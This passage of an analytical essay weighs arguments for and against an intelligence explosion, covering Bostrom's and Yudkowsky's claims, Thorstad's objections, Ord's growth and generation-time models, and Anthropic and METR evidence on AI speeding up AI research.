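Bostrom supports the first case by appealing to Moore's law. He supposes that a system's abilities double every 18 months while human effort stays constant. Its rate of improvement is then proportional to I, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. The inference is valid, but Thorstad rejects both assumptions. Doubling the number of transistors doesn't double intelligence, and the chip industry had to increase its research effort eighteenfold to keep the doublings going, so on these figures recalcitrance has been rising.

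Bostrom also lists ways in which AI could improve quickly, such as running on better hardware or absorbing the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason why they should lead to superintelligence. Developers have since trained language models on vast collections of text, which gave the models a wide range of abilities but didn't suddenly make them superintelligent. Bostrom suggests two other possibilities, that a single clever insight might be enough or that general reasoning might suddenly take over the work of improvement, but Thorstad says he gives no evidence for either.

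### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had similarly identified the key issue as the returns a system gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He looked for evidence in Moore's law, computer chess and human evolution. For example, our ancestors' brains kept growing, which he took to mean that additional brain tissue became more useful over time, presumably because the brain's wiring also improved. If the benefits had shrunk quickly, the disadvantages of a large brain would probably have stopped the growth.

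This is some evidence that returns don't collapse just above the level of an ape. But our ancestors did not design their own brains, so it shows little about how much greater intelligence helps a designer make better designs. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve, so that historical evidence could rule some of the curves out.

Economists and AI researchers have since built models of this kind. Ord describes one by Tom Davidson and colleagues from 2026, which assumes that AI can already do research as well as people. It begins with a standard equation for the growth of technology:

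growth in A per year = k · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

- A is the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress.
- β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.
- k is a constant.

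If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives

growth in A per year = k · C^λ · A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Growth speeds up if r is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the model gives these results:

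| | β exceeds λ by 0.2 (r = 0.8) | β equals λ (r = 1) | λ exceeds β by 0.2 (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten, about a thousandfold increase | 20.2 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

The model counters part of Thorstad's case, because growth can still accelerate in it as ideas become harder to find. Even when β is the larger number and the percentage growth rate keeps falling, efficiency rises a thousandfold in about twenty years, which would fit Chalmers' timetable of decades.

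However, A in this model measures software efficiency, not intelligence. A thousandfold increase provides a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability. Ord calls this a labour explosion and thinks it may be a lower limit on what could happen, since the AI could also do research on becoming more intelligent. But the equation has no separate term for the computers that researchers need for experiments. If a thousand times as many researchers had to share the same machines, most of them might spend their time waiting.

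### How long each generation takes

In these equations, improvement is continuous, like a population that grows a little every second. But a better training method doesn't help until someone uses it to train a model. Ord therefore treats an intelligence explosion as a series of steps, and calls the time each round of the feedback loop takes the *generation time*.

He proves that intelligence can reach infinity by a definite date only if two conditions both hold:

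- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
- The gains add up without limit.

Generation times of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 1. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't, because their total grows without limit. The size of the gains matters little. Adding one unit of intelligence per generation is enough to reach infinity if the first condition holds, but if it fails, even multiplying intelligence by an ever larger factor is not enough.

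Generation times almost certainly can't approach zero. Ord estimates that a new technology for making chips takes decades, a better way to train models takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. Rewriting that software changes only a small part of the system, so he expects the improvements to run out soon unless the model changes too. The self-modifying coding programs fit this expectation, since their gains tended to taper off while their models stayed fixed.

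A singularity in the strict sense is therefore very unlikely, but an explosion in Chalmers' sense doesn't require one. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. The first takes a year to produce, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The first 24 generations take about nine years and multiply intelligence by almost ten. The next 25 take just over two years and bring the total increase to more than a hundredfold. At one year per generation, the same increase would take 49 years.

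Broadly, Ord expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, continue at a fast but steady percentage once that time reaches its minimum, and then level off below some ceiling. Growth could also fizzle out much earlier, either because the gains shrink as in McDermott's series or because the first system has a limitation it can't overcome.

Measurements along the way may not show which of these is happening. If a system's abilities grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth is accelerating, but the abilities would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. Gains could also shrink for a while before a new method increases them again. Ord accepts that rising returns are some evidence for an explosion and falling returns some evidence against. But near the borderline a tiny difference in returns changes the long-term outcome, and existing measures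 of AI ability are rough. This weakens Chalmers' appeal to Turing and limits what anyone can conclude from a single period of falling research productivity.

### Evidence from inside an AI company

AI systems have become much better at parts of AI research. CORE-Bench tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that success rates on this test rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of its range fifteen months later. The non-profit METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR could measure.

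Anthropic acknowledges that public tests like these can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Ord adds that a system's score on METR's measure could in principle rise to infinity without the system being infinitely intelligent. An infinite score would mean only that the system never failed at that kind of task, and it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity.

Anthropic's internal figures are more relevant but hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different shares in their headlines, but both report that human review of code has become the bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that AI does not speed up limit the overall gain. If writing code were 40% of the effort of producing a new model and AI made it instantaneous, the whole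 process would be only 1.7 times as fast, and the gain would be smaller if people had to spend longer checking the code.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000. Progress could still speed up by much less than a hundredfold. If λ, the exponent on research labour, is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research labour makes progress only ten times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

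Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall soon because its curves show no sign of flattening. That is weak evidence, because a curve that later levels off can at first look just like one that never does. In 1960, for example, world population growth showed no sign that it would soon slow, but it did.

METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* examines Anthropic's assessment of the risks of automated research, covering models up to Claude Opus 4.6. It notes that earlier METR research found it hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. METR also thinks Anthropic's argument doesn't account for the possibility that AI speeds up research substantially before automating all of it. Thorstad's example supports this, since automating nine-tenths of a process could make it almost ten times as fast.

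Even a large speed-up wouldn't by itself confirm the proportionality thesis. If every new model made research twice as fast as people could do it alone, progress would be permanently faster but would not keep accelerating. To test the thesis, a company could give two successive models the same staff, computers and time, and compare how much each improved a new system. If the better model produced a proportionately better system, that would directly support the thesis, though only for those two generations. Ord suggests an easier measurement, which is to require the leading laboratories to report how long each round of training takes and whether that time is falling.
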